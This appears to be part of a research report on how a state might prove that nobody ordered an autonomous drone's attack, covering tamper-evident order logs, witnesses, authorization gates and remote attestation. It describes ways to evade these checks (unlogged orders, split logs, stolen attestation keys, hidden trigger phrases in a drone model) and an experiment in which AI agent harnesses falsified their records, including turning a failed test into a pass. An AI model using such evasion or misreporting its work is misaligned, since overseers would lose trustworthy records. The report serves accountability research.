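The score's low weight on records is the more serious problem for a state that wants to prove its innocence. A system that left no log would score zero for auditing, but if it were perfect in every other respect, its total would still be 0.90, enough to pass when π is 0.85. Nayak and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that each part of the score should be checked separately, which would catch such a system, but their treaty clause mentions only the total.

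The clause also doesn't say what evidence would show that an action was outside the programmed limits. It applies only to autonomous actions, so it doesn't require the state to prove that the system acted without an order. B's main question about the sinking would have to be settled before anyone could use the clause.

### Proposals closest to a denial

We found no published scheme for proving that nobody ordered an attack by a military AI. One may exist, perhaps in work on cyberattacks, since states have long had reason to deny involvement in them. Several proposals address parts of the problem, but none of them would create a record of orders.

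The American think tank CNAS (2021) noted that a country in B's position may not know whether an autonomous system's attack on its forces was a deliberate signal or an accident. CNAS suggested an agreement on how autonomous systems should behave when they meet another country's forces, modelled on the 1972 agreement that regulated encounters between American and Soviet ships. Outsiders could check whether drones followed the rules without seeing their software. If A's drones had followed such rules for years and then broke them once, B would have some reason to suspect a fault, but it would also have to consider that A might have ordered the drones to break them.

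*Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) recommends that the United States and China agree on a way to announce that an uncrewed vessel or aircraft has "gone rogue". If A warned B an hour before the sinking that it had lost control of its drones, B could move its ship or fire on the drones, so A would have risked losing them to prevent the attack. A warning sent after the sinking would add nothing to A's denial. A government might also send a false warning before an attack it had ordered.

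Shugart's longer CNAS report, *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), lists what states could and could not readily verify about each other's drones. Weapons, markings and movements are often visible from outside, but according to the report, it is hard to verify whether a drone is under remote control or acting autonomously. A claim that a drone has escaped control would presumably be at least as hard to check.

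Some evidence doesn't depend on A. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, explains how investigators might detect the use of autonomous weapons from reaction speeds, intercepted orders and the remains of drones. If B recovered one of the drones and found that it could not receive commands, that would be strong evidence that nobody had steered it by radio. Kallenborn wants to catch states that break a ban, but the same finding would support part of A's account. It would rule out an order sent during the patrol, but not one given beforehand. Military drones may also encrypt their data or destroy themselves, so B might recover nothing useful.

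### Why the reversed purpose changes the design

A state can prove that a human ordered an attack by producing one genuine order that covers it, but to prove that nobody did, it has to account for every channel through which an order could have reached the drones, for the whole period when one could have been given. A glass box could help prove that there was no order only if it recorded far more than the moment of firing. It would have to keep running when nobody was giving orders, so that an inspector could tell whether no orders were given or someone had switched off the recorder.

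State A would also have to disclose more. A state that wants to prove human control of an attack can release the recording of that attack and keep the others secret. To prove that it did not order the attack, State A would have to let an inspector search all its orders to the drones, including many unrelated to the ship, because an order to sink it might be among them.

The greatest difference is in a dishonest state's incentives. Under Gubrud and Altmann's treaty, a commander who orders an attack has a strong reason to use the console with the glass box, because the recording protects the state from an accusation. If A's commanders wanted to sink the ship and deny it afterwards, they would give the order without using the glass box. The log would then be the same whether or not they gave the order, which is why Zhao requires evidence that can rule out an unrecorded action, such as a record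 by another writer. A could reduce the problem by making unrecorded orders useless, for instance by fitting each drone with an authorization gate that ignores any command missing from the log.

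## How order logs are sealed and how the software that obeys them is attested

An authorization gate that ignores unlogged commands helps A only if B also has reason to believe that A cannot rewrite the log undetected and that the drones really run the gate's software. Cryptographers have worked on tamper-evident logs since the 1990s, and each improvement closes a gap in the previous design.

Say that A sends its three drones eight orders on the morning of the sinking, and that drone 2 sinks the ship at 08:50.

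| Order | Time | Drone | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 06:00 | 1 | Begin patrol |
| 2 | 06:01 | 2 | Begin patrol |
| 3 | 06:02 | 3 | Begin patrol |
| 4 | 07:30 | 1 | Move to north sector |
| 5 | 08:20 | 2 | Move to east sector |
| 6 | 08:40 | 3 | Hold position |
| 7 | 09:10 | 2 | Return to base |
| 8 | 09:15 | 1 | Return to base |

### Signed entries, chains and erased keys

In the simplest log, A's commander signs each order and a computer stores it. But if A had deleted a ninth order, "sink the patrol ship", B would still find eight valid signatures. An outsider cannot tell an honest archive of signed records from a curated one, as Mih (2026) points out in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)*, a draft internet standard for logs that stay with the organisation that writes them.

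A hash chain ties the entries together. The computer calculates a chain value for each order from the order itself and the previous chain value:

c₅ = H(c₄, order 5)

Here H is the hash function. Since c₄ depends in the same way on order 4 and c₃, the last value, c₈, depends on all eight orders and their sequence. If A deletes order 5, every later value changes, and anyone who kept the old c₈ will notice. If nobody outside A kept it, A can recalculate the rest of the chain in a fraction of a second and sign the new version.

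Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, made such rewriting harder by having the computer destroy its own keys. Their log starts with a secret key, k₁, which a trusted machine elsewhere also holds. The computer uses the current key to calculate an authentication code for each entry. This works like a signature, except that the person checking it needs the same secret key. As soon as the computer has written the entry, it hashes the key to get the next one and overwrites the old one:

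k₂ = H(k₁), k₃ = H(k₂), and so on

Someone who seizes the computer after order 6 finds only k₇. A hash cannot be run backwards, so the intruder cannot recover k₅ and write a false order 5 with a valid code. The trusted machine still has k₁, so it can calculate every key and check the whole log.

This protects A against a hacker or a disloyal technician, and it would protect the log aboard a drone that B's navy recovered from the sea. But it does little to protect B against A. An earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, acknowledges that no security measure can protect entries written after an attacker takes over, because the attacker then controls what the machine writes. From B's point of view, A has been in the attacker's position since the first entry. Kelsey likewise wrote in a 2006 message, quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting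 bit of a quote*, that these logs work only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

Whoever owns the trusted machine, whether A's navy or a neutral government, holds k₁ and can forge the entire log, because that key yields all the later ones. Kelsey credits Jason Holt with a version that uses digital signatures, so people can check the log without being able to forge it.

Schneier and Kelsey also proposed linking the logs of several machines. Each machine sends its current chain value to another machine, which records the value in its own log. If drones 2 and 3 had done this at 08:45, A could not alter drone 2's earlier entries without also altering drone 3's log. The method becomes useful to B once one of the linked machines is outside A's control.

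### A tree of eight orders

Chains are slow to check because, to prove that one order belongs to a chain, A has to supply data for every entry between that order and the latest chain value. Crosby and Wallach (2009) reported in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a log of 80 million events contained one randomly chosen event, while their prototype, which used a hash tree, needed about 3 kilobytes.

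To build the tree for A's log, the computer hashes each order, which gives h₁ to h₈. It then hashes these in pairs, so h₁ and h₂ give h₁₂, h₃ and h₄ give h₃₄, and so on. It hashes the results in pairs to get h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, then hashes those two to get a single top hash, which depends on all eight orders.

If B already has the top hash, A can prove that order 3 is in the log by disclosing the order and three hashes:

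1. B hashes order 3 to get h₃, and combines it with h₄, which A supplies, to get h₃₄.
2. B combines h₃₄ with h₁₂, also from A, to get h₁₂₃₄.
3. B combines h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈, the last hash from A, and compares the result with the top hash.

If the two match, order 3 is in the log exactly as A disclosed it, and B has seen none of the other orders. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of a million orders, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

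The tree also lets an outsider check that A has only added to the log. A neutral government might have received the top hash, h₁₂₃₄, at 07:45, when the log contained four orders. At 09:15 it receives the new top hash along with h₅₆₇₈. It combines h₁₂₃₄ with h₅₆₇₈, gets the new top hash, and knows that the first four orders are unchanged. In most logs the old and new orders do not fill separate halves of the tree like this, but the proof still needs only a few hashes for each level.

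Someone has to make these checks. Crosby and Wallach stress that if a log's owner knows nobody will ever compare a particular top hash with the others, the owner can tamper undetected with the entries that hash covers. Their design assumes at least one auditor who cannot be corrupted.

### Proving that an order is absent

So far, A can prove that an order is in the log. To support its denial, it has to prove that an order is not there, and a tree sorted by time is badly suited to this. A could open every order to drone 2, but B would not know whether A had left any out.

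A second tree, sorted by drone and then by time, solves this. Drone 1's three orders take positions 1 to 3, drone 2's orders of 06:01, 08:20 and 09:10 take positions 4 to 6, and drone 3's two orders come last. A discloses positions 5 and 6, with three hashes for each. When B recalculates the top hash, it sees whether each entry is on the left or right at every level, which determines the entry's position. From the top down, position 5 is right, left, left and position 6 is right, left, right. The positions are adjacent, so the tree contains no order to drone 2 between 08:20 and 09:10.

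An earlier order could still have caused the attack, so A also discloses positions 3 and 4. Position 3 is drone 1's last order, so position 4 must be drone 2's first. B now knows that the tree contains exactly two orders sent to drone 2 before the sinking, "begin patrol" and "move to east sector", and can read both.

The proof fails if the tree is not properly sorted, because A could hide an attack order to drone 2 at the far end, among drone 3's orders, where none of these disclosures would reveal it. An order to the whole group causes a similar problem unless A enters it once under each drone. Somebody therefore has to check the complete sequence. A Google design document describes a searchable structure built from a log. It separates the checks that every user can make from a "full audit", which requires the entire dataset and which Google expects only a few dedicated auditors to carry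 out. In A's case, such an auditor would see every order to the drones.

Crosby and Wallach's alternative keeps the log in chronological order. Whoever writes an entry can flag it, for instance as "permits use of weapons", and every branch of the tree above a flagged entry gets the flag too. A can then list all flagged orders and prove the list is complete by showing that the branches it left closed have no flag. If no order has the flag, the top of the tree is enough to prove that. But a commander who wanted to hide an attack order could leave it unflagged. A fixed rule that computed the flag from the order's text would be harder to cheat, though an auditor would have to check that A had applied it. Neither method can reveal an order that A never entered.

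### Checkpoints and witnesses

All these proofs start from a top hash that B trusts. A can provide one by regularly giving an outside party a checkpoint, which is a signed hash of the whole log at that moment. In Mih's design, each checkpoint also includes the number of entries, the size and hash of the previous checkpoint, and the time. The log's owner declares the longest interval it will leave between checkpoints, so a missing one is noticeable. Orders added since the last checkpoint have no outside protection yet, so A could still backdate an entry during this short period.

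The orders never leave A, but the number of log entries does, so B might see A's order traffic rise before an operation. Mih suggests padding the log with dummy entries where this matters, but does not specify how.

Besides storing checkpoints, the outside party can act as a witness in Mih's sense. A witness compares each new checkpoint with the last one it accepted from the same log and countersigns only if the new log extends the old one. It must treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering. A service that only timestamps checkpoints does not offer this protection, and neither does a witness that A runs itself or an intermediary like Altmann's, which would only compare hashes of individual recordings.

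One witness is still not enough if A keeps two logs. A could run the drones from a log that contains the attack order and show B another that does not. Each log could be consistent with its own earlier versions. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) explains that people who use a log cannot detect such a split unless they learn which checkpoints others have seen. It proposes that witnesses compare the checkpoints, which can prevent a split view instead of revealing it afterwards.

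If A and B agree on seven witnesses and accept a checkpoint only when five have signed it, two conflicting checkpoints would need ten signatures. At least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does, so A would have to corrupt three of the seven. The system would still work with two witnesses offline. This follows the general rule that tolerating f dishonest participants takes 3f + 1 participants. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) applies the rule to more than 3,000 witnesses, where a group of 1,000 could not rewrite a log's history.

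B should be one of the witnesses, because it trusts itself and would receive only hashes. It could not frame A by inventing a checkpoint, since every checkpoint carries A's signature. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) makes this point about two logs that record each other's top hashes, and adds that this gives no security if both logs are dishonest. Two witnesses from A's closest allies would therefore do little to persuade B.

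Networks of witnesses already exist for civilian software logs. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, custodians around the world hold 15 small devices built for this purpose. Although the custodians are spread out, a single team is behind the devices, and the article counts them as one "reputational unit". Two hostile governments would want witnesses backed by more than one organisation. Such witnesses also do not check what a log contains, so they would countersign a log full of false entries.

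### What sealing costs

Measurements from two systems for AI agents suggest that keeping such logs takes little computing. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents a program that records the actions of AI agents on a personal computer in a hash tree. The program took between 0.7 and 1.3 milliseconds per action and could handle about 400 actions a second. Proving that an entry was in a log of 10,000 took 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

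*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) tested software that logs decisions about what an AI system may do, and found that most of the slowdown comes from making sure that a record survives a crash. The software handled 27,193 requests a second when it let the system continue before the record was safely on disk. When it waited for the disk each time, it handled about 242, and the typical delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. Building and signing a tree for 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds.

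The faster setting is risky on a weapon, because a drone that explodes could destroy the record of what it had just done. A delay of 16 milliseconds hardly matters for orders that people write. Both tests ran on ordinary computers, though, without a radio link or outside witnesses. For A's fleet, waiting for witnesses to countersign would probably take much longer than the hashing.

Neither system is designed to prevent tampering by its owner. Zhang notes that someone with full control of the computer could stop the program, change the stored records and rebuild the tree. Beshane likewise does not try to defend against an attacker who replaces the code, keys and logs together. A has that much control over its own drones, so B needs some assurance about the software as well as the log.

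### How an authorization gate would use the log

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a component similar to an authorization gate. It is meant to let inspectors check, without reading all of a drone's secret software, that an AI could not fire the drone's weapon. The drone's designers would put the weapon controls in an open section and leave the rest closed. A small program between the two would filter instructions. It might accept target coordinates from an AI in the closed section but block the command to fire unless it came from a human. Inspectors could read the whole program because it would be short.

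This design is meant to prove that a human is in control. To support a denial, A would have to connect the gate to the log. The gate would store the public keys of A's commanders and of the seven witnesses. Each order would arrive with the commander's signature, the hashes that prove its place in the tree, and a checkpoint signed by at least five witnesses. The gate would connect the firing circuit only if all of these were valid and the order's target, area, time and weapon matched what the drone was about to do. It could make these checks without a radio link once the order had arrived. The gate would reject any attack order that bypassed the log, even one from A's president.

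Such a gate also helps because, as Mih acknowledges, a witnessed log cannot prove that its owner keeps no other log. If the gate accepts orders from only one log, and B can verify this, B knows which log the drones obeyed.

Commanders would dislike the delay. With a checkpoint every ten minutes, a fleet under attack might wait that long for permission to shoot back. A could send checkpoints every few seconds. Or it could build in an emergency override, but B would then suspect that A had used it to sink the ship.

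If the gate controls the firing circuit and works properly, the drones cannot sink a ship unless a logged order covers the attack. A's statement that nobody ordered the sinking then implies that the gate failed, which B's inspectors could investigate on the surviving drones. A could instead place the gate only on incoming commands and let the drones choose when to fire. The drones could then attack without an order, which would make A's account easier to reconcile with the command log, but this arrangement is clearly more dangerous for B's sailors.

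A should also log the actions the gate blocks. Zhang's program rejects any action that no permission covers and can hold a risky one until a person approves it. It logs the actions it holds but, by default, not the ones it rejects. A record of nine blocked attempts by A's drones to fire at patrol ships would support the claim that the drones were acting by themselves. If anyone had read that record, it would also show that A had been warned.

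### Remote attestation

B cannot see which software is running inside A's drones. Remote attestation addresses this by having a chip sign a statement about the software it started.

The process begins when the chip is switched on. A small program that the manufacturer fixed in the chip hashes the next program before running it. Engineers call this "measuring" the program. The chip keeps the result in a special register that software can add to but not overwrite:

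new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)

Each program then measures the next in the same way, until the gate's software is running. The final value depends on every program in the sequence, so modified gate software would produce a different value.

To check a drone, B's inspector sends the chip a random number. The chip replies with the register's value, the random number and details such as the version of its built-in software, all signed with a key that is supposed never to leave the chip. The random number shows that the reply is not a recording of an earlier one. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

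The inspector then has to know what the value should be. To work that out, B needs the gate's source code and a way to build from it exactly the program that A installed. The witness devices that transparency.dev describes are designed to allow this. Their hardware and software designs are public, anyone can reproduce the software from its source, and the start-up checks begin with code fixed in the chip.

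A drone lost in the attack can't provide an attestation afterward, so state A would have to collect statements from its drones before each patrol, using random numbers from the witnesses, and enter them in the log. Even then, each statement would describe only the software loaded at startup. An intruder who later exploited a flaw might change the running program without changing the register.

B also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could certify a key that exists outside any chip and use it to sign anything. If the factory is in A, B has little reason to rely on the certificate. If the factory is in B, A may fear that the chip contains a hidden way to disable A's drones. A manufacturer in a third country would have to convince each government that the other had not influenced it.

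Attested software can still act on false inputs. If someone feeds a drone false position signals, the correct gate may approve an attack outside the permitted area. The gate would also approve an order to destroy a radar station at certain coordinates, even if the commander who signed it knew that B's patrol ship was anchored there. Similarly, Beshane's software records the identities and times it receives without verifying them.

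The chip can hash the file that contains the AI model, which lets B confirm that A has not swapped it, but the hash does not show how the model behaves. If A's engineers had trained the model to attack B's patrol ships, attestation would only confirm that the drone was running that model.

### The 2025 attacks on attestation hardware

In 2025, academic researchers published three ways to break this kind of protection on commercial server processors. The processors offered "confidential computing", which keeps a program's memory encrypted even from the machine's owner and attests the program to outsiders. In each attack, someone with physical access put a small device between the processor and its memory. The first two, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory, and Intel acknowledged that they put its attestation keys at risk. The third, TEE.fail, worked on the newer type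 and affected AMD's processors as well as Intel's. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, the TEE.fail device costs about $1,000.

According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail could also expose attestation keys that an attacker could use to undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. With a stolen attestation key, a dishonest A could run any software it liked and still send B a correctly signed statement that the approved gate was running.

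Intel and AMD both say their products are not meant to prevent attacks that need physical access, and Intel (2025) maintained this position after TEE.fail. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue mitigations. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly what such hardware is supposed to protect against. The Battering RAM research considered attacks by dishonest cloud employees, data-centre technicians, police forces and people who tamper with parts during shipping, SecurityWeek reported. A's navy would have better access than any of them, because it owns the drones and can keep them in a workshop for as long as it wants.

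Software updates have fixed some other flaws in this hardware. In February 2025, Google disclosed that AMD's processors did not properly check the signature on their own low-level code, so an attacker could load a malicious version. AMD issued updates, and an inspector can tell from the version number in an attestation statement whether a machine has them.

The weakness behind TEE.fail is harder to remove because it results from using weaker encryption to keep chips fast. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's post, early versions of the technology protected at most 256 megabytes of memory and could use stronger encryption. Server chips often have to encrypt terabytes, and the stronger method would slow them down considerably. An authorization gate needs very little memory, so a chip designed for one could perhaps use the stronger method or keep everything inside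 the processor. Its designers would still have to assume that A might open the chip itself.

### Tamper-resistant hardware on AI chips

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware that could resist tampering by a state with physical access to it. They would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. This processor would monitor all data entering or leaving the AI chip and could sign claims about it, for instance that nobody had used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the guarantee processor's secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. The design would be public so that rival governments could examine it, but they would also need to be satisfied with how the parts were made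 and shipped.

The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, which a group of states might jointly control. It could block the AI chip if the chip's owner failed to install a regular update, perhaps every three months. Governments might accept this in a data centre, but a navy would probably be far less willing to let a group that included its rival switch off its drones.

The proposal is mainly about data centres. Petrie and colleagues also mention military drones, where the hardware might verify which limits on behaviour A had programmed, but they call this use more speculative. They describe preventing anyone from swapping the chip during a conflict as "very difficult". A swap would be enough to stop the system from supporting A's denial. Technicians could remove the sealed chip, keep it running on a bench where it continued to sign truthful statements, and fit the drone with another.

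The researchers are confident that some version of the idea is technically feasible, but expect early versions may have to compromise on security. The same enclosure might suit an authorization gate, a much simpler device than an AI chip. A would still have to show that the weapon could not fire without the gate.

### Checking code after an inspection

An inspection before the patrol would give B some assurance without special chips, but A could change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Mittelsteadt considers several ways to detect such a change, but assumes that a state with enough determination and money could defeat any of them. The aim is to make cheating expensive and likely to be discovered in time.

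The simplest method is for inspectors to hash the drone's code and keep the hash. After the sinking, they could hash the code of the surviving drones and compare. A match would suggest that A had not removed a built-in attack order to hide it. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the drone that would hash the code from time to time and broadcast the result. The main risk Mittelsteadt mentions is that someone might break the hash function, which he considers very improbable. It would be easier for A to tamper with the device so that it kept broadcasting the old hash, so B would need attestation for the device too.

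Code obfuscation would let inspectors keep a scrambled copy of the program that still runs but that nobody can understand, and compare it directly with a later copy. But the report cites an estimate by DARPA, the US military's research agency, that the best techniques of the time took only about a day to defeat. The code might also help B find weaknesses in A's drones, even if it stays scrambled.

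The third option uses the faint radio emissions that electronic circuits give off. A sensor on the drone would learn the normal pattern of emissions and alert inspectors if it changed. The sensor would not need to read any code, which makes it attractive for secret systems. Mittelsteadt cites DARPA-funded research that used a nearly identical method to detect malicious software more than 99% of the time. But the drone sensor is still theoretical. Ageing circuits, power lines or radar jamming could all change the pattern, so it would be hard to use in a strait where two navies are jamming each other's radar.

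## What a log with no order in it can prove

After the sinking, A opens its order log to B's inspector, who finds no order to attack the ship. A's argument that nobody ordered the attack then has four premises:

1. Every order to the drones left an entry in the log.
2. Nobody has removed or changed an entry since.
3. A has shown the inspector the whole log for the period.
4. No entry permits the attack.

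If all four premises are true, nobody gave the drones a specific order or a standing authorization that covered the sinking, though A's leaders may still have tolerated or wanted it. Cryptography supports the premise that no entries were removed or changed well, but gives much weaker support to the premise that every order left an entry. That premise is the weakest of the four because anyone planning an attack they meant to deny would keep the order out of the log.

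### Removed, withheld and coded entries

A hash chain reveals a change in the middle of a log but not the loss of its last entries. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) imagines an AI agent that refunds a customer 450 dollars just before a database crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. After the restart, the chain is shorter but still verifies, and no trace of the refund remains. In Shaw's tests, a database that confirmed records before they were safely on disk lost seven decisions over five runs, and every chain verified.

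A could lose an order sent at 08:46 in this way, and the chain would look the same whether the power failed or an officer pulled out a plug. Checkpoints lodged with witnesses protect everything up to the latest checkpoint. To protect the last few minutes of records, A could follow Shaw's rule that the system gives no permission until it has stored the record. Shaw crashed, froze and disconnected parts of such a system in 70 runs with about 156,000 requests, and found a record of every decision the system had returned. This is good evidence that the rule prevents accidental loss, but the tests ran on one laptop and did not include an owner who wanted records to disappear.

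A might also show B a flawless log of its radio messages but withhold the log of the drones' maintenance ports. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed design for investigating harm done by groups of AI agents. Under it, a system's owner publishes a sealed list of the channels it records and those it knows it does not, before the system starts work. Each recorded channel numbers its messages. If drone 2's radio log goes from message 5 to message 7, the inspector knows that A has lost or withheld message 6. The published list also stops A from claiming after the sinking that it had never recorded the maintenance ports. But the numbering cannot reveal an order sent through a channel whose messages are not numbered.

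With the whole log in hand, the inspector still has to understand it. At 08:20, A ordered drone 2 to "move to east sector". A's engineers could have trained the drone to treat that phrase as a signal to attack B's patrol ship, in which case an entry that looks innocent was the order. Sardianos and colleagues propose replaying an incident many times with one event removed, using recorded inputs and the same version of the AI model. In a simplified form, they measure:

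effect of the order = P(sinking) − P(sinking without the order)

Suppose that the drone sinks the ship in 90 of 100 replays, and in 88 when the inspector removes the 08:20 order. The effect is 0.02, so the order made almost no difference. If removing the order instead cuts the sinkings from 90 to 3, the order mattered a great deal, but perhaps only because the drone would otherwise never have met the ship. The inspector could test this by rewording the order so that it still sends the drone to the same place. If the drone then doesn't attack, the original wording probably carried a hidden meaning. Sardianos and colleagues warn, however, that failing to find a cause within the limits of a search is "never exoneration". The replays would also require A to hand over its AI model and sensor data.

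An entry that permits the attack does not always disprove A's denial. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of the total, arrived after the program had stopped waiting for them. Shaw concludes that an auditor cannot treat a recorded decision as proof that the action took place. If A's log contained an attack order from 08:49, A could try to show that drone 2 had not received the order when it fired at 08:50. That might show that the order did not cause the attack, but B would also have learned that A wanted the ship sunk.

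### Orders that never enter the log

Officials do discuss attacks outside official channels. In March 2025, the US defence secretary and other senior officials used a group chat on Signal, a private encrypted messaging app, to discuss air strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. When the Pentagon's inspector general asked for the secretary's messages, the chat's settings had already deleted some of them. The investigators had to rely partly on a transcript in *The Atlantic*, whose editor had been added to the chat by mistake. Without that mistake, they would have had a much poorer record of what the secretary wrote. The United States never denied the strikes, so this was not a case of hiding an order.

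American courts accept a missing record as evidence that something did not happen if people would ordinarily have recorded it, a condition that A would struggle to meet. In *United States of America v. William Eugene Robinson* (1976), a bank robbery case, a witness claimed to have received a cheque that day, and the prosecution challenged him by pointing out that there was no record of it. The Second Circuit allowed this because such a cheque would ordinarily have been recorded. The federal rule on public records, set out in the U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, similarly requires that the office regularly kept records of that kind and that someone searched for them diligently.

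A's log might pass this test for patrol orders, since A records thousands of them. But A would not ordinarily record a secret order to sink a foreign ship, so even a log that is reliable for routine orders could be useless to B, which only wants to know whether A gave that secret order.

Designers of tamper-evident logs know that the logs can be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a sealed log for AI agents, calls completeness "an explicit non-goal". The system protects events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that every event will reach it.

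A can reasonably reply that the log need not cover every conversation in its government, only what the drones receive. Orders can reach the drones only through physical inputs, such as a radio, a satellite link, a maintenance port or a memory card loaded before the patrol. An inspector can check a list of inputs much more easily than the private phones of A's leaders. An authorization gate also makes the drones ignore anything that has not passed through the log. How much this helps depends on whether B believes that the list is complete and that the gate was running on the drone that fired.

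### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that even a perfectly sealed log cannot replace that belief. The proofs are about claims such as "a person approved every email our AI agent sent", but the reasoning also applies to A. Zhao considers rules that take a set of records and return the verdict "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". A rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

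Two different histories of the morning of the sinking would produce the same log for A. In the first, A's officers send drone 2 only its orders to begin patrol and move east, and the AI decides by itself to attack. In the second, they send the same two orders, and an officer also orders the attack through a private satellite link. A rule that uses only the log has to give the same verdict on A's denial in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

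Zhao uses this argument to show that an organisation's own records can never support its claim if the organisation could have left out a violation without changing anyone else's records. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by outsiders do not help, because they protect only the entries that the organisation chose to submit. An order that A never entered changes none of them, so the two histories would look the same even if all seven witnesses were honest and B were one of them.

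The log in this argument has integrity because nobody has altered its entries, but it may be incomplete. In a hypothetical example from Zhao, a firm's signed log lists three emails with attachments that its AI agent sent to outsiders, and every signature is valid. The firm's mail gateway, which other staff run, shows four. The agent might have sent the extra email, but a person could also have used the same account, so the gateway's record reveals the gap but not its cause. Likewise, if a relay station had passed four messages to drone 2 and A's log contained three, B would know that a message was missing but not what it said.

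A has to use Zhao's method to show that no authorization existed, rather than that one did. In the example of the email to a press address, the firm's claim of authorization fails because the authorization server, which a different team runs, has a complete log with no grant for that email. Similarly, if somebody outside A's control kept a complete log of every permission given to the drones, and none covered the ship, A's denial that it gave an order would have real support. Zhao also considers a case where the server's log for one hour is lost. The verdict for an email sent in that hour is then undecidable, because an approval missing from the surviving records may still have existed.

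The proof assumes that the outside record is accurate and that the audited organisation cannot influence it. B would want to check both assumptions itself. Zhao's standard is also stricter than any government's, because it requires a sound rule, one that is never wrong, while B's leaders have to decide whether to strike back on evidence that leaves some doubt. A log that cannot prove A's denial may still give them more reason to believe it.

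### What an outside record caught in the Hearsay experiment

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seals and outside records on AI agents that write software. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, normally also writes the record of what the agent did. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness's record and made the harness write false entries as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the AI model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model did not produce. The chain verified on all 28 records because they were already false when the harness sealed them.

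The researchers also kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded everything passing between the harness and the model, every program started, and every file changed on the computer. They found all 28 falsehoods by comparing this ledger with the harness's record, looking for events missing from the record and for entries in the record with no matching event.

A larger test came closer to a real audit. The researchers fixed the rules for the comparison before the runs began, used a model from another company, and altered one item in each of 66 copied records. The comparison caught 64 of the alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also found that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had dropped some of the model's requested actions from its records in 19 of 28 runs. Nobody had planted this fault, and the affected records looked complete.

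Careful reading was a poor substitute for the ledger. In an earlier part of the study, people and AI models judged records without it. Dai and colleagues report that the best AI model noticed about half of the alterations, while panels of three people, deciding by majority, noticed 37%. B's inspector should therefore not expect to notice, just by reading A's log, that an order is missing.

The ledger worked partly because the researchers controlled the setup. The harness could reach the model only through the program that wrote the ledger, and the people running the computer were honest. A's drones may have several inputs, and A runs them. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a ledger proves nothing if its operator rewrites it. To check their own ledger, they obtained the model company's copies of all 708 exchanges in the larger test, and every copy matched exactly. A's drones probably carry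 their AI on board, so no outside company would have such copies.

In another experiment, the researchers made a harness change a failed software test into a success before the result reached the model or the record. The part of the ledger that covered model traffic therefore contained the false result. The part that monitored the computer directly had recorded how the test program actually ended, and it exposed the change in all 11 runs in which the software test had failed. A device that records orders to A's drones should likewise monitor the drones' receivers directly. If it relied on reports from A's control station, it would copy any false report into the second record.

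### Who could write a second record of military orders

The closest military equivalent of the mail gateway would be a communications relay that every message to the drones has to pass through. Without reading the orders, the relay could store the time and a hash of each encrypted message, and after the sinking B could check that A's log accounted for all of them. If A's own communications command ran the relay, it might satisfy A's auditors, but B would regard both records as A's. Sardianos and colleagues similarly argue that nobody within the same organisation can defeat a recorder that colludes with the suspects, and that the best hope is that its record will conflict with somebody else's.

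A neutral company or government could run the relay instead, but A's navy would dislike depending on it. The operator could see when A's orders became more frequent and could cut the drones off in a crisis. Instructions that engineers loaded in port would also bypass the relay. To make the relay useful, A would have to give each drone a single sealed receiver and let inspectors examine every other way to load instructions.

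A treaty body is less independent of A than it looks, because in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme its hashes come from the glass boxes on A's own consoles and weapons. It would have no record of an order sent from a console without a glass box. To fill this gap, the treaty body would need its own device on the drone's receiver. Altmann also suggests that investigators collect witness accounts and search the internet, which might occasionally turn up an order that A's equipment did not record.

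B would trust its own intelligence services more than either of these. Kallenborn notes that states may intercept orders or discussions of plans to use autonomous weapons, and A cannot edit what B has recorded. B could also use its intercepts to test A's log. If B had picked up 40 transmissions to the drones during the week, it could ask A to match each one to an entry, even if B could not decrypt them.

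A's log could match every transmission B intercepted and still omit a secret order. If B intercepts a fifth of all transmissions and A sends one secret order, B has an 80% chance of missing it, however many routine messages match the log. B might also refuse to tell A which transmissions it had intercepted, since that would reveal how well it can listen. B could then convince itself that A's log was incomplete but would have trouble convincing anyone else.

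B's own evidence may also disprove A's story. Kallenborn writes that the absence of a chip designed for AI in a recovered drone is strong evidence that the drone could not act autonomously. A would then struggle to blame the drone's AI for the attack.

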